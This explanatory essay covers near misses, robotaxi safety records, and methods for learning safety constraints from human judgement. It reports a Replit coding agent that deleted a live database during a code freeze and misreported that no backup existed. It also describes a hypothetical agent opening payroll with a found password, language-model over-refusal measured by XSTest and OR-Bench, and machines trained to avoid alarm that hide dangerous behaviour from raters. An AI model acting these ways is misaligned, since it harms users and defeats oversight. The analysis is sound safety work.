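The residents of Happyville were wrong to fear their water, but people who fear a machine are sometimes right, even if it never hurts them. Suppose an automated car fails to detect a red light and drives through it at 40 km/h while the junction happens to be empty. No one is hurt, but the act is still dangerous because the car would have done the same if someone had been crossing.

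One way to tell a near miss from alarming but harmless behaviour is to ask what would have had to be different for someone to get hurt. The incident at the junction was a near miss because the presence of one pedestrian would have been enough. The arm at the bench was so slow that it wouldn't have injured the worker even if it had failed to stop.

We should judge an act's safety by the information the system had, or should have had, when it acted, because hindsight makes every lucky act look safe. For example, if we take it as given that a junction was empty, running a red light there carried no risk.

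### When near misses predict accidents

Accidents provide few lessons when they are rare. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026), a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, notes that US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years. Bauranov explains that aviation also learns from near misses, which pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report in confidence to a NASA-run system since 1976. Automated cars have no equivalent system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires their operators to report crashes but not near misses, sensor failures or emergency braking.

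Near misses are useful only if they are related to accidents. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane et al., 2026) cites two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and where one is frequent, the other should be too.

Li and colleagues tested the second condition for hard braking. They took braking data from cars using Google's Android Auto and compared it with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. The researchers then fitted a model in which the expected crash rate depends on the hard-braking rate $h$ and on features such as road type, ramps and the number of lanes:

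$$\text{crash rate} = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log h + \ldots)$$

Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and the relationship was statistically significant, but it was much stronger in Virginia (estimated $\beta_1$ of 0.23) than in California (0.02). With natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia ($2^{0.23} \approx 1.17$) but only about 1.4% more in California. The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from earlier years, so the study can detect only causes that persist, such as the layout of a road.

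The layout of one freeway junction in California causes both hard braking and crashes. Two ramps lie about 100 metres apart, so cars joining and leaving the freeway cross each other's paths at high speed. Hard braking there was more than 70 times as frequent as on the average California freeway, and the junction had more than 80 crashes in ten years.

Where drivers brake hard also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight intersections with traffic lights, which found that hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. A driver who brakes hard that far back may well have come upon a queue unexpectedly.

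These studies compare places, and their results don't carry over to single manoeuvres. Frequent hard braking on a road shows that drivers there often have to stop suddenly, but any one of those stops may have prevented a crash. A constraint against every hard stop would also penalise the stops that prevent crashes.

Short gaps are similarly limited as evidence of danger, because the harm they could lead to depends on the situation. On a motorway, a short gap can lead to a crash if traffic ahead brakes suddenly. A car that squeezes past a parked van at walking pace also leaves a short gap, but the worst likely result is a scratch.

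### How much an alarmed report reveals

People's alarm can reveal hazards that no sensor threshold covers. An engineer can write a cost function only for hazards somebody has thought of. The worker at the bench may notice that today's parts have sharp edges, which the force limits for blunt contact don't cover. If the worker is still alarmed when the cost function gives zero, the function may be missing a hazard.

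How likely this explanation is depends on how common hazards are and how often people take fright at harmless behaviour. Suppose that 1% of a machine's manoeuvres are hazardous, and that people report alarm after 80% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the rest. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, combines these figures. If $H$ means that a manoeuvre was hazardous and $A$ that someone reported alarm,

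$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.008}{0.107} \approx 7.5\%.$$

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 manoeuvres are hazardous, and 80 of those cause alarm. If 990 of the other 9,900 also cause alarm, then only 80 of the 1,070 manoeuvres that cause alarm are hazardous.

A report of alarm makes a hazard seven and a half times as likely, which is a good reason to look at the machine's recordings but usually not enough to forbid the manoeuvre. A rule against everything that alarmed someone would forbid 990 harmless manoeuvres to prevent 80 hazardous ones, and it would miss the 20 hazardous ones that alarmed nobody. The rule is worthwhile only if performing a hazardous manoeuvre is, on average, at least 12 times as bad as giving up a harmless one. If the manoeuvre could kill a child and saves only ten seconds, a 7.5% chance of a hazard is enough, and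 the machine should stop doing it until someone has investigated.

Further reports can establish whether a manoeuvre was hazardous, but only if they are independent. Alarm is eight times as likely after a hazardous manoeuvre as after a harmless one, so each independent report of alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 8. Two such reports raise the probability to 39% and three to 84%. But if three people dislike the same raised arm on a robot dog, the second and third reports add almost no evidence of danger.

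How strongly an alarmed report indicates danger depends just as much on earlier testing. If engineers have already shown that at most one in 100,000 of the arm's approaches is hazardous, an alarmed report raises the probability that an approach was hazardous, but that probability stays below one in 10,000. Once they have investigated a worker's complaint and found no sharp edge or other hazard, they learn very little about danger from hearing the same complaint again, though they still learn that the worker is afraid.

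### Crash records and their gaps

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have now driven far enough that people's alarm about them can be compared with their crash rates. The most recent figures come from Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance on similar streets in the same cities would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death. Its cars had about 3, which is 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians.

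An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller advantage on a broader measure, crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin (Benzinga, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*).

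Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. It also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers has the same limit. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash isn't counted. The comparison also leaves out cases where a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman thinks such comparisons are only a starting point. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that a software update or a move to a new area can make past results a poor guide to the future, and that showing a lower death rate may take years. Bauranov's figures support his point about deaths. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles and been in crashes that killed two people, compared with the 2.2 deaths expected at the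 average US rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. The difference in serious-injury crashes, 3 against an estimated 58 for human drivers, is much too large to be chance, although a flaw in that estimate could account for part of it.

Koopman's other objection would hold even with perfect data. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on marked crossings near schools by speeding cars that ran a red light. Few people would call those cars safe enough. An average can hide a "risk hot spot", a pattern of incidents with a common feature, such as school buses or construction sites. Koopman therefore wants robotaxis to meet several constraints at once, including no worse overall harm than human drivers cause, no added risk for any group of road users and no unjustified breaking of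 traffic rules. He argues that with a single score, safety gains for some people can outweigh the safety of others.

A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked whether it was worth accepting cars that were worse in a few rare situations if they saved many lives overall. Koopman replied that society will in practice compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. The reader's point is a strong reason not to ban the cars, but it does little to justify leaving the rare situations alone, because a company can usually fix a problem such as how its cars behave near school buses without reducing the number of lives they save elsewhere.

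### Unexpected braking

Regulators have acted on two kinds of robotaxi behaviour that usually hurt nobody. One is unnecessary hard braking. NHTSA (2024) investigated the robotaxi company Cruise and analysed 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist.

That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops. The crash rate for unnecessary stops could be higher, because NHTSA selected events by thresholds such as deceleration rate, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Cruise recalled its software but disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and argued that unexpected braking was rare (Cruise, 2024).

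The investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar result. NHTSA (2025) found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In its recall, Zoox stated that the software may have "reacted over-cautiously" or wrongly anticipated a collision. Its cars put people behind them at risk by braking for dangers that didn't exist, so making a machine more sensitive to possible danger doesn't necessarily make it safer.

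The stops that caused no crash included both near misses, such as an unnecessary hard stop with a motorcycle close behind whose rider managed to brake, and stops that were alarming but probably harmless because the road behind was empty and the passengers were belted. NHTSA's published summaries don't give the distance to the vehicle behind, so we can't tell from them how many of Cruise's 7,632 stops were of each kind.

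NHTSA also looked at Cruise cars that had stalled in the road. None of the incidents it reviewed led to a crash or injury, and it concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car is and how easily other drivers can see it. A stalled car with its hazard lights on in a quiet street is mostly a nuisance, but the same car in front of a fire station is a hazard, even if no fire engine needs to get out while it is there.

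### Stopped school buses and closed lanes

The other behaviour is driving past school buses that have stopped with their red lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin documented 19 such violations by Waymo's cars and schools in Atlanta another six. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* adds that children were visible in six of the videos a local television station reviewed.

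In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). But 25 passes without an injury are weak evidence of safety. If each pass has a probability $p$ of injuring a child, the probability that $n$ independent passes all end without injury is $(1-p)^n$. Even at an appalling rate of one injured child per hundred passes, all 25 would end without injury 78% of the time.

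The pass with the student in the road was clearly a near miss. Passes with no child in view are harder to classify, but a stopped bus can hide a child who is about to cross, which is why drivers have to stop for it. Every child may already have been on the bus during some of these passes, but a pass was still a near miss unless the car could determine before it moved that no child was there.

People's alarm was valuable here because the problem would not have appeared in crash reports. Human judgement also failed in one case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus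 with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A system that learned only from these people's behaviour would have learned to pass it too.

Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025 and recalled the software in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

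California acted on near misses more forcefully. From 11 November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. They were still near misses if workers or machinery could have been in the cars' way, which is a risk whenever a car fails to detect a closure. Later that month, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, and The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that a remedy was still in development.

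### Software agents and permission

Luck can also make a software agent's actions look safer than they were. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission. The agent told him the deletion could not be undone, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

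The recovery made the outcome nearly harmless, but the deletion was still a near miss. The agent had not checked for a usable backup before deleting the data, and afterwards it reported that there was none. If Lemkin had believed this, he might have lost the records for good. If the agent had first made a backup and tested it, the same deletion would have been harmless, though it would still have broken the code freeze.

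Breaking the freeze is a separate reason to call the deletion a violation. A case with no risk makes this clearer. Suppose an agent looking for a colleague's start date finds a password in an old message. It uses the password to open the payroll system, reads the date, and closes the system without copying or changing anything. The date is no secret. The access causes no harm, carries no risk, and alarms nobody because nobody notices it. It is still a violation because the agent had no permission to open the payroll system.

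One reason to object is that the company is entitled to decide who opens its payroll system, whatever the outcome. Similarly, English law lets a landowner sue a trespasser who crosses a field without damaging anything. Another reason is that permissions protect people from an agent's mistakes about what is harmless. This agent judged correctly, but a limit that agents may ignore whenever they think it safe doesn't protect anyone from an agent that judges wrongly.

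A strict rule of this kind need not make agents petty, because an agent can usually ask for access that people forgot to grant but would happily have given. In an emergency it may not have time to ask, and a breach can then be justified, just as a car may cross a solid line to avoid a child. Koopman's constraint on traffic rules allows such exceptions. Unlike a permitted act, a justified breach still calls for an explanation afterwards.

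The same reasoning applies to school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is picking up students. A robotaxi that could detect with certainty that every child was safely on board would still break that law by driving past, even though it endangered no one.

Conversely, a permitted command can look like an attack. Suppose a company's security team tells an agent to scan the company's own network for weak points, using a method that can't disrupt the machines. The scan looks much like the first stage of a break-in, so an engineer on the night shift who sees it is right to raise the alarm. But the engineer can check the agent's authorisation in a minute, and once they find it, they have no reason to object. A person who watched recordings of the agent's work without a list of its permissions would probably flag the scan and overlook the visit to the payroll system.

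## What a constraint learned from human judgement contains

The main methods for learning a constraint use different kinds of input from people, but they all assume that people's actions or answers reflect safety. If people also react to how alarming a behaviour looks, the learned cost function will include that reaction. For example, someone may flag the security scan but overlook the visit to the payroll system, and those flags may be used as training data. A method that takes them at face value would stop the agent from running a harmless scan and let it go on using other people's passwords.

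### What experts avoid

Some methods ask for no ratings. They watch experts do a task and infer what the experts must have been avoiding. In the standard form, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the designer supplies the reward and assumes that experts never break the constraint but otherwise favour whatever earns more reward. Let $\tau$ be a run, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and let $r(\tau)$ be its total reward. Under a set of constraints $C$, the probability that an expert produces the run is

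$$P(\tau \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{r(\tau)}/Z_C & \text{if } \tau \text{ obeys } C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the runs that $C$ allows. Forbidding something that no expert did makes $Z_C$ smaller, so every demonstration becomes more likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely, adding them one at a time.

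Suppose a robot arm can bring a part to a worker by three equally fast routes: low across the bench, high above it, or close past the worker's face. Experts guide the arm 20 times and never take it past the face. Without a constraint, each demonstration has a probability of 1/3. Forbidding the route past the face raises that probability to 1/2 and makes the 20 demonstrations together $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as likely. The method therefore forbids the route, and would do so whether the experts avoided it to protect the worker's eyes or only because they knew that people hate having an arm there.

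The method also depends on the designer's reward being complete. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If experts care about the worker's comfort and the designer's reward leaves it out, the method can only attribute their detours to a constraint.

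Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example of something that is hard to define but easy for an expert to avoid. Their method starts with a controller that does the task without regard for safety:

1. Simulate the controller and record the states it visits.
2. Train a neural network to give those states a score near 1 and the states that experts visit a score near −1.
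3. Stop the controller from entering states with high scores, simulate it again, and retrain the network on the new states.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

Yang and Sibai point out that if experts depart from the controller's route for reasons other than safety, the network also learns to forbid safe states. The same can happen when experts are unable to take a faster route. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with competent people who take inefficient routes because their controls restrict how they can move a robot, and the faster routes they didn't take may be safe.

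Some methods deliberately treat states outside the expert demonstrations as probably unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) do this in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, but they try to limit the resulting caution by judging each step separately, so that one unfamiliar step doesn't make a whole run count as unsafe and the agent can learn to return to familiar states.

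All of this makes a machine too cautious, but demonstrations can also make it too bold, because experts don't avoid hazards they haven't noticed.

### Which of two runs people prefer

Another approach shows people two runs and asks which is safer. The usual way to turn their answers into costs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $C(\tau)$ is the learned cost of a run, the model predicts that a rater will prefer $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

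$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\bigl(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the costs are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either trajectory. If the cost of $\tau_2$ is higher by 1, the rater prefers $\tau_1$ 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the cost function until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

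Comparisons between runs can't establish a limit, because adding 10 to every cost leaves every prediction unchanged. Raters therefore also label each run safe or unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, with a cost of zero. The probability that a rater calls a run $\tau$ safe is then $\sigma(-C(\tau))$.

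A cost function can get every comparison and every label right and still be a bad constraint, because the constraint limits the average cost and the comparisons show only how the runs rank. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 and the tenth has a true cost of 200. The average is 29, which breaks a limit of 20. If the learned function correctly ranks the tenth run worst but gives it a cost of only 40, the learned average is 13, which is within the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because one accident, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, makes another more likely. A few runs are therefore far worse than the rest, whereas the standard model tends to spread costs evenly around the middle.

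Their remedy is a "dead zone". For a run labelled unsafe, training aims for a cost above a margin $\delta$ instead of just above zero, by replacing the predicted probability of an "unsafe" label, $\sigma(C(\tau))$, with $\sigma(C(\tau)-\delta)$. This raises the costs of the unsafe runs and therefore the estimated average.

Li and colleagues list "uncomfortable maneuvers" next to potential collisions among the unsafe outcomes that are hard to specify by hand. A designer who agrees with them will want the constraint to include some discomfort. But with a single cost function, an uncomfortable turn counts as less serious than a collision only to the extent that raters happened to give it less weight.

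### Labels on stretches of a run

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, do without comparisons. A person watches a whole run, then labels each stretch of it. A stretch is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, so the probability that it is safe is the product of the probabilities for its individual steps. This product is almost zero for a long stretch, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of the stretch it belongs to. If a step of some kind appears $g$ times in safe stretches and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the method estimates

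$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{g}{g+b}$$

and assigns a cost of 1 if this is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

When people label stretches of behaviour, the learned constraint can forbid harmless steps that often occur alongside dangerous ones. If an arm lowers a part gently 100 times, and 60 of those times are in the same stretch as a dangerous swing, the method estimates the gentle lowering's probability of being safe at 0.4 and forbids it. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned cost can be too high but not too low, so an agent that respects the learned limit also respects the true one. But the proof assumes that people label stretches according to the true cost. If they label a stretch unsafe because a harmless swing frightened them, that label counts against the gentle lowering in the same way. The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that nobody notices.

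To save effort, the method collects labels only when a run contains enough states that the rater hasn't seen before. This is sensible if the labels are about danger. But people in the startle experiments by Kirschner and colleagues reacted much more often to the arm's first approach than to later ones, so labels collected only on new behaviour may well reflect more alarm than those collected once people are used to the machine.

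Li and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots. In one task, a robot drives to a series of targets, and in another it must press the right button while obstacles move around it. Each contact with an obstacle adds to the cost. The reward column shows how well the robot did the task.

| How the agent got its cost function | Targets: true cost (limit 20) | Targets: reward | Button: true cost (limit 40) | Button: reward |
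|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true cost | 20.7 | 23.5 | 38.3 | 9.0 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 27.0 | 24.3 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| Bradley-Terry model with a dead zone and other changes | 18.5 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 8.7 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 | −2.0 |

The standard model broke both limits, although it was about as accurate as the improved one at telling safe runs from unsafe ones (82% against 80% in the button task). The method that spreads labels over whole stretches made the robot so cautious that it hardly did its task, which Li and colleagues attribute to the length of the stretches. When Chirra and colleagues labelled every step separately in their own tests, the robot did almost as well on the target task as one given the true cost.

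A script produced all the labels in these robot experiments by calculating them from the true cost. The results therefore show how well each method recovers a cost function when the labels reflect only contact with obstacles, but not what happens when a real worker dislikes the look of a manoeuvre.

### A separate cost model for language models

Language models offer evidence from real raters. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters say which of two answers they prefer and the model learns to produce answers that people would choose. A single preference combines several judgements. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. A rater who can express only one preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm privately.

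In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and the labels set its zero point as described above. The language model then learns to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

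After three rounds of this, the share of harmful answers to a set of test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%. Raters also agreed more often when they answered separate questions about helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). This is fairly good evidence that people can judge two considerations separately when asked, though raters still disagreed on a third of the safety judgements.

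Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the limit. For a designer worried about alarm, the bigger problem is that Safe RLHF separates harm from helpfulness but not from how harmful an answer looks. The 14 categories may well help, because they make raters name a kind of harm, but a rater who is shocked by an answer can still tick one.

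### What all raters have in common

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from the more realistic assumption that each judgement mixes several objectives in unknown proportions. They split the reward behind a rater's choices into two parts,

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and $z$ stands for the type of rater. The part $r_{\text{user}}$ covers individual goals, such as a preference for going fast. The part $r_{\text{share}}$ is a large penalty for anything unsafe, and it is the same for everyone.

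If the penalty for unsafe runs is large enough to outweigh any difference in taste, every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward function learned from enough of these choices will also rank every safe run above every unsafe one. But the function also reflects the raters' tastes, and if one type of rater supplies a big enough share of the data, it ranks all runs exactly as that type would.

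To avoid this, they learn several styles of behaviour, one for each type of rater they infer from the data, and let the agent do new tasks only by combining those styles. If every type avoids something, the agent should avoid it too. They tested this on six simulated robot tasks. In the results below, a reward of 1 matches that of an agent that knows the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 matches that of an agent that ignores safety.

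| What the agent learned safety from | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choices based only on safety | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Mixed choices, with a single learned reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Mixed choices, with separate styles (two versions) | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

Safety-only choices gave the best result, so the mixing made the result worse. Learning separate styles recovered much of the loss. But the raters were again simulated, and Lin and Brown assumed that they all agree about safety.

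Agreement among real raters filters out the fears of an unusually nervous visitor, but it can't distinguish danger from alarm that most people feel. If almost everyone finds a robot dog's raised arm menacing, this method will treat the raised arm as unsafe, even if it isn't dangerous. The method will also probably dismiss a worker's objection as personal taste if that worker is the only one experienced enough to notice that today's parts have sharp edges.

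### Harm and alarm in one number

The effect is easy to derive. Give each run an expected harm $H$, which is the probability of injury multiplied by its severity, and an alarm level $A$. Suppose that raters respond to both, with weights $a$ and $b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(a\,[H(\tau_2) - H(\tau_1)] + b\,[A(\tau_2) - A(\tau_1)]\bigr).$$

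The learned cost function predicts $\sigma(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))$. With unlimited data, training makes the two probabilities equal for every pair of runs, which is possible only if

$$C(\tau) = aH(\tau) + bA(\tau) + k,$$

where $k$ is a constant that the safe and unsafe labels determine. So the cost function that the designer wanted to be a measure of harm approaches $aH + bA$.

More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't separate its terms. If a second group of raters didn't care about alarm, and the expected harm of each run happened to be $aH + bA$, they would answer every question as the first group did. A designer who saw only the answers couldn't tell which group gave them. Real reactions may not follow a weighted sum, but the same problem arises with any formula that combines harm and alarm into one judgement.

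Suppose that $a = b = 1$ and raters call a run unsafe if the sum exceeds 0.2. The numbers below are invented. In the fast pass, a light arm with a well-tested stop moves quickly past a worker's shoulder. In the quiet hazard, a slow arm carries an unguarded blade past the worker's wrist.

| | Harm $H$ | Alarm $A$ | $H + A$ | With a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.601 | Forbidden |
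| Quiet hazard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.100 | Allowed |

The constraint forbids the fast pass and allows the quiet hazard, which is 50 times as harmful. Lowering the limit enough to forbid the quiet hazard would still forbid the fast pass, and raising it enough to allow the fast pass would let a machine that alarms nobody do even more harm. Even at a limit of 0.2, such a machine could be 200 times as harmful as the fast pass.

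For the quiet hazard to cost more than the fast pass, the raters' weights would have to satisfy

$$a\,(0.05 - 0.001) > b\,(0.6 - 0.05), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{b} > 11.2.$$

On these scales, they would have to care about harm more than 11 times as much as about alarm, and also recognise the blade as dangerous. If they overlook the danger, $a$ is effectively zero for that hazard.

A designer could easily miss the problem in testing. In many runs harm and alarm rise together, as when a heavy robot comes fast around a corner, and a cost function that has learned their sum will rank those runs correctly. It goes wrong when a run is harmful but not alarming, or alarming but not harmful, and it will still pass if the designer checks it against more labels from the same raters.

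### How to tell the two apart

The easiest remedy is to ask raters two questions, such as how likely the behaviour was to hurt someone and how much it frightened them. The agreement figures from Safe RLHF suggest that this would make raters' answers more consistent. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) makes it possible to check this, at least for language models, because its raters gave both an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same model responses. A similar dataset for robots, with separate ratings of danger and fear, would be useful.

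Asking two questions probably won't be enough, because frightened people tend to think they are in danger. Suppose asking specifically about injury cuts the weight of alarm to a tenth, so that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. The fast pass then scores 0.061 and the quiet hazard scores 0.055, which is still the wrong order. Raters also can't report a hazard they didn't see, however the question is worded.

Engineers can use information the raters lack, such as contact forces, stopping tests and accident records, to estimate $H$ for a sample of runs. If two runs both have an estimated harm of 0.001 but learned costs of 0.601 and 0.051, the difference of 0.55 isn't due to any harm the engineers know about. With enough such runs, a designer can estimate $a$ and subtract $aH$ from the learned cost. The remainder may be alarm, or it may include a hazard the engineers missed, so someone should check the runs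 where it is largest before discarding it.

Raters might also judge better if they could see outcomes. After watching the arm sweep past the shoulder, they could watch what happens when the stopping function fails and the arm touches the worker at its actual speed. For the blade, they could watch the same movement with the wrist a few centimetres to one side. Raters should see a range of outcomes, not just the one that occurred, because they would conclude from a single lucky outcome that the blade was safe.

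The cleanest method is an experiment that changes how a behaviour looks without changing how dangerous it is. Hashimoto and colleagues came close to this when they had a robot dog walk past people with its arm raised or folded away. If $H$ is the same in both versions, the difference in learned cost is

$$C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2) = b\,[A(\tau_1) - A(\tau_2)],$$

which is alarm and nothing else. The designer can then train the cost function to give both versions the same cost. This works only if the danger really is the same, including the danger that a startled person will jerk a hand into something sharp.

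The reverse experiment keeps the appearance the same and changes the danger. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests. In one, a robot has to move a desk lamp near a glass pitcher. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, but in one version the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle, so moving the lamp would drag the pitcher off the table. In another test, the robot has a folded cloth that it has used to wipe up paint. The scene looks the same whether or not the robot finished rinsing the cloth, and the test is whether the robot will then use it to wipe a light-coloured chair.

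Tsai and colleagues want to find out whether the robot detects the difference, but the same pairs could also test raters. If raters give both versions of the lamp scene the same score, their judgements contain no information about the cord, and the designer has to get that part of the constraint from another source.

### Refusals triggered by alarming words

Some language models already have limits that respond to alarming features rather than to harm. They refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles that of a dangerous one. For example, a model may respond with a lecture on violence when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

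XSTest, a 2023 test set, measured this with 250 harmless requests of that kind and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Llama 2, released by Meta that year, refused more than a third of the harmless requests outright when it ran with its original safety instructions. In 2024, OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 requests written by a language model. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, as one would expect if they were responding to features that both kinds share.

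These results are for models that are now several generations old. The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported that the model refused well under 1% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test. This figure isn't comparable with the one for Llama 2, because the requests were different and XSTest's were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals. But it suggests that safety training doesn't have to cause excessive refusal.

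A cost model can produce such refusals. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe no matter how unhelpful it is. If the cost model has learned to assign a high cost to text about killing, a correct answer about killing a Python process may get a cost above zero, while a refusal stays below it. The reward model will score the correct answer higher, but when the average cost is over the limit, training increases the weight on cost until the language model refuses. Dai and colleagues give this kind of reason for their warning against pursuing harmlessness too far.

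If nearly every training request that contained the word "kill" was harmful, a model could learn to refuse on the word alone, even when the request is a question about Python. This could happen even if the raters judged every request perfectly, and they may never have seen a question about Python. These refusals therefore show that a learned constraint can respond to alarming features, but they are weaker evidence that it learned to do so from the raters' own alarm.

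In either case, the remedy is to train on pairs that separate alarming wording from harm, such as a question about killing a computer process and a question about killing a neighbour. The pairs also have to include harmful requests that sound innocent, such as one for a friendly message that will persuade an elderly customer to read out a bank security code. A model that had learned only to avoid alarming words would write that message.

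## What happens when training rewards reassurance

Any machine penalised during training for alarming people can avoid the penalty by giving up dangerous behaviour, or by behaving dangerously in ways that people don't notice. For example, a language model that avoids only alarming words can still do harm using friendly language.

### Two ways to avoid the penalty

Take the slow arm that carries an unguarded blade past a worker's wrist, and suppose that its raters have started to object to the blade. Let $h$ be the probability that the arm carries the blade past the wrist on a given run, $q$ the probability that a rater notices, and $p$ the penalty if one does. Leaving false alarms aside, the average penalty per run is

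$$p \times h \times q.$$

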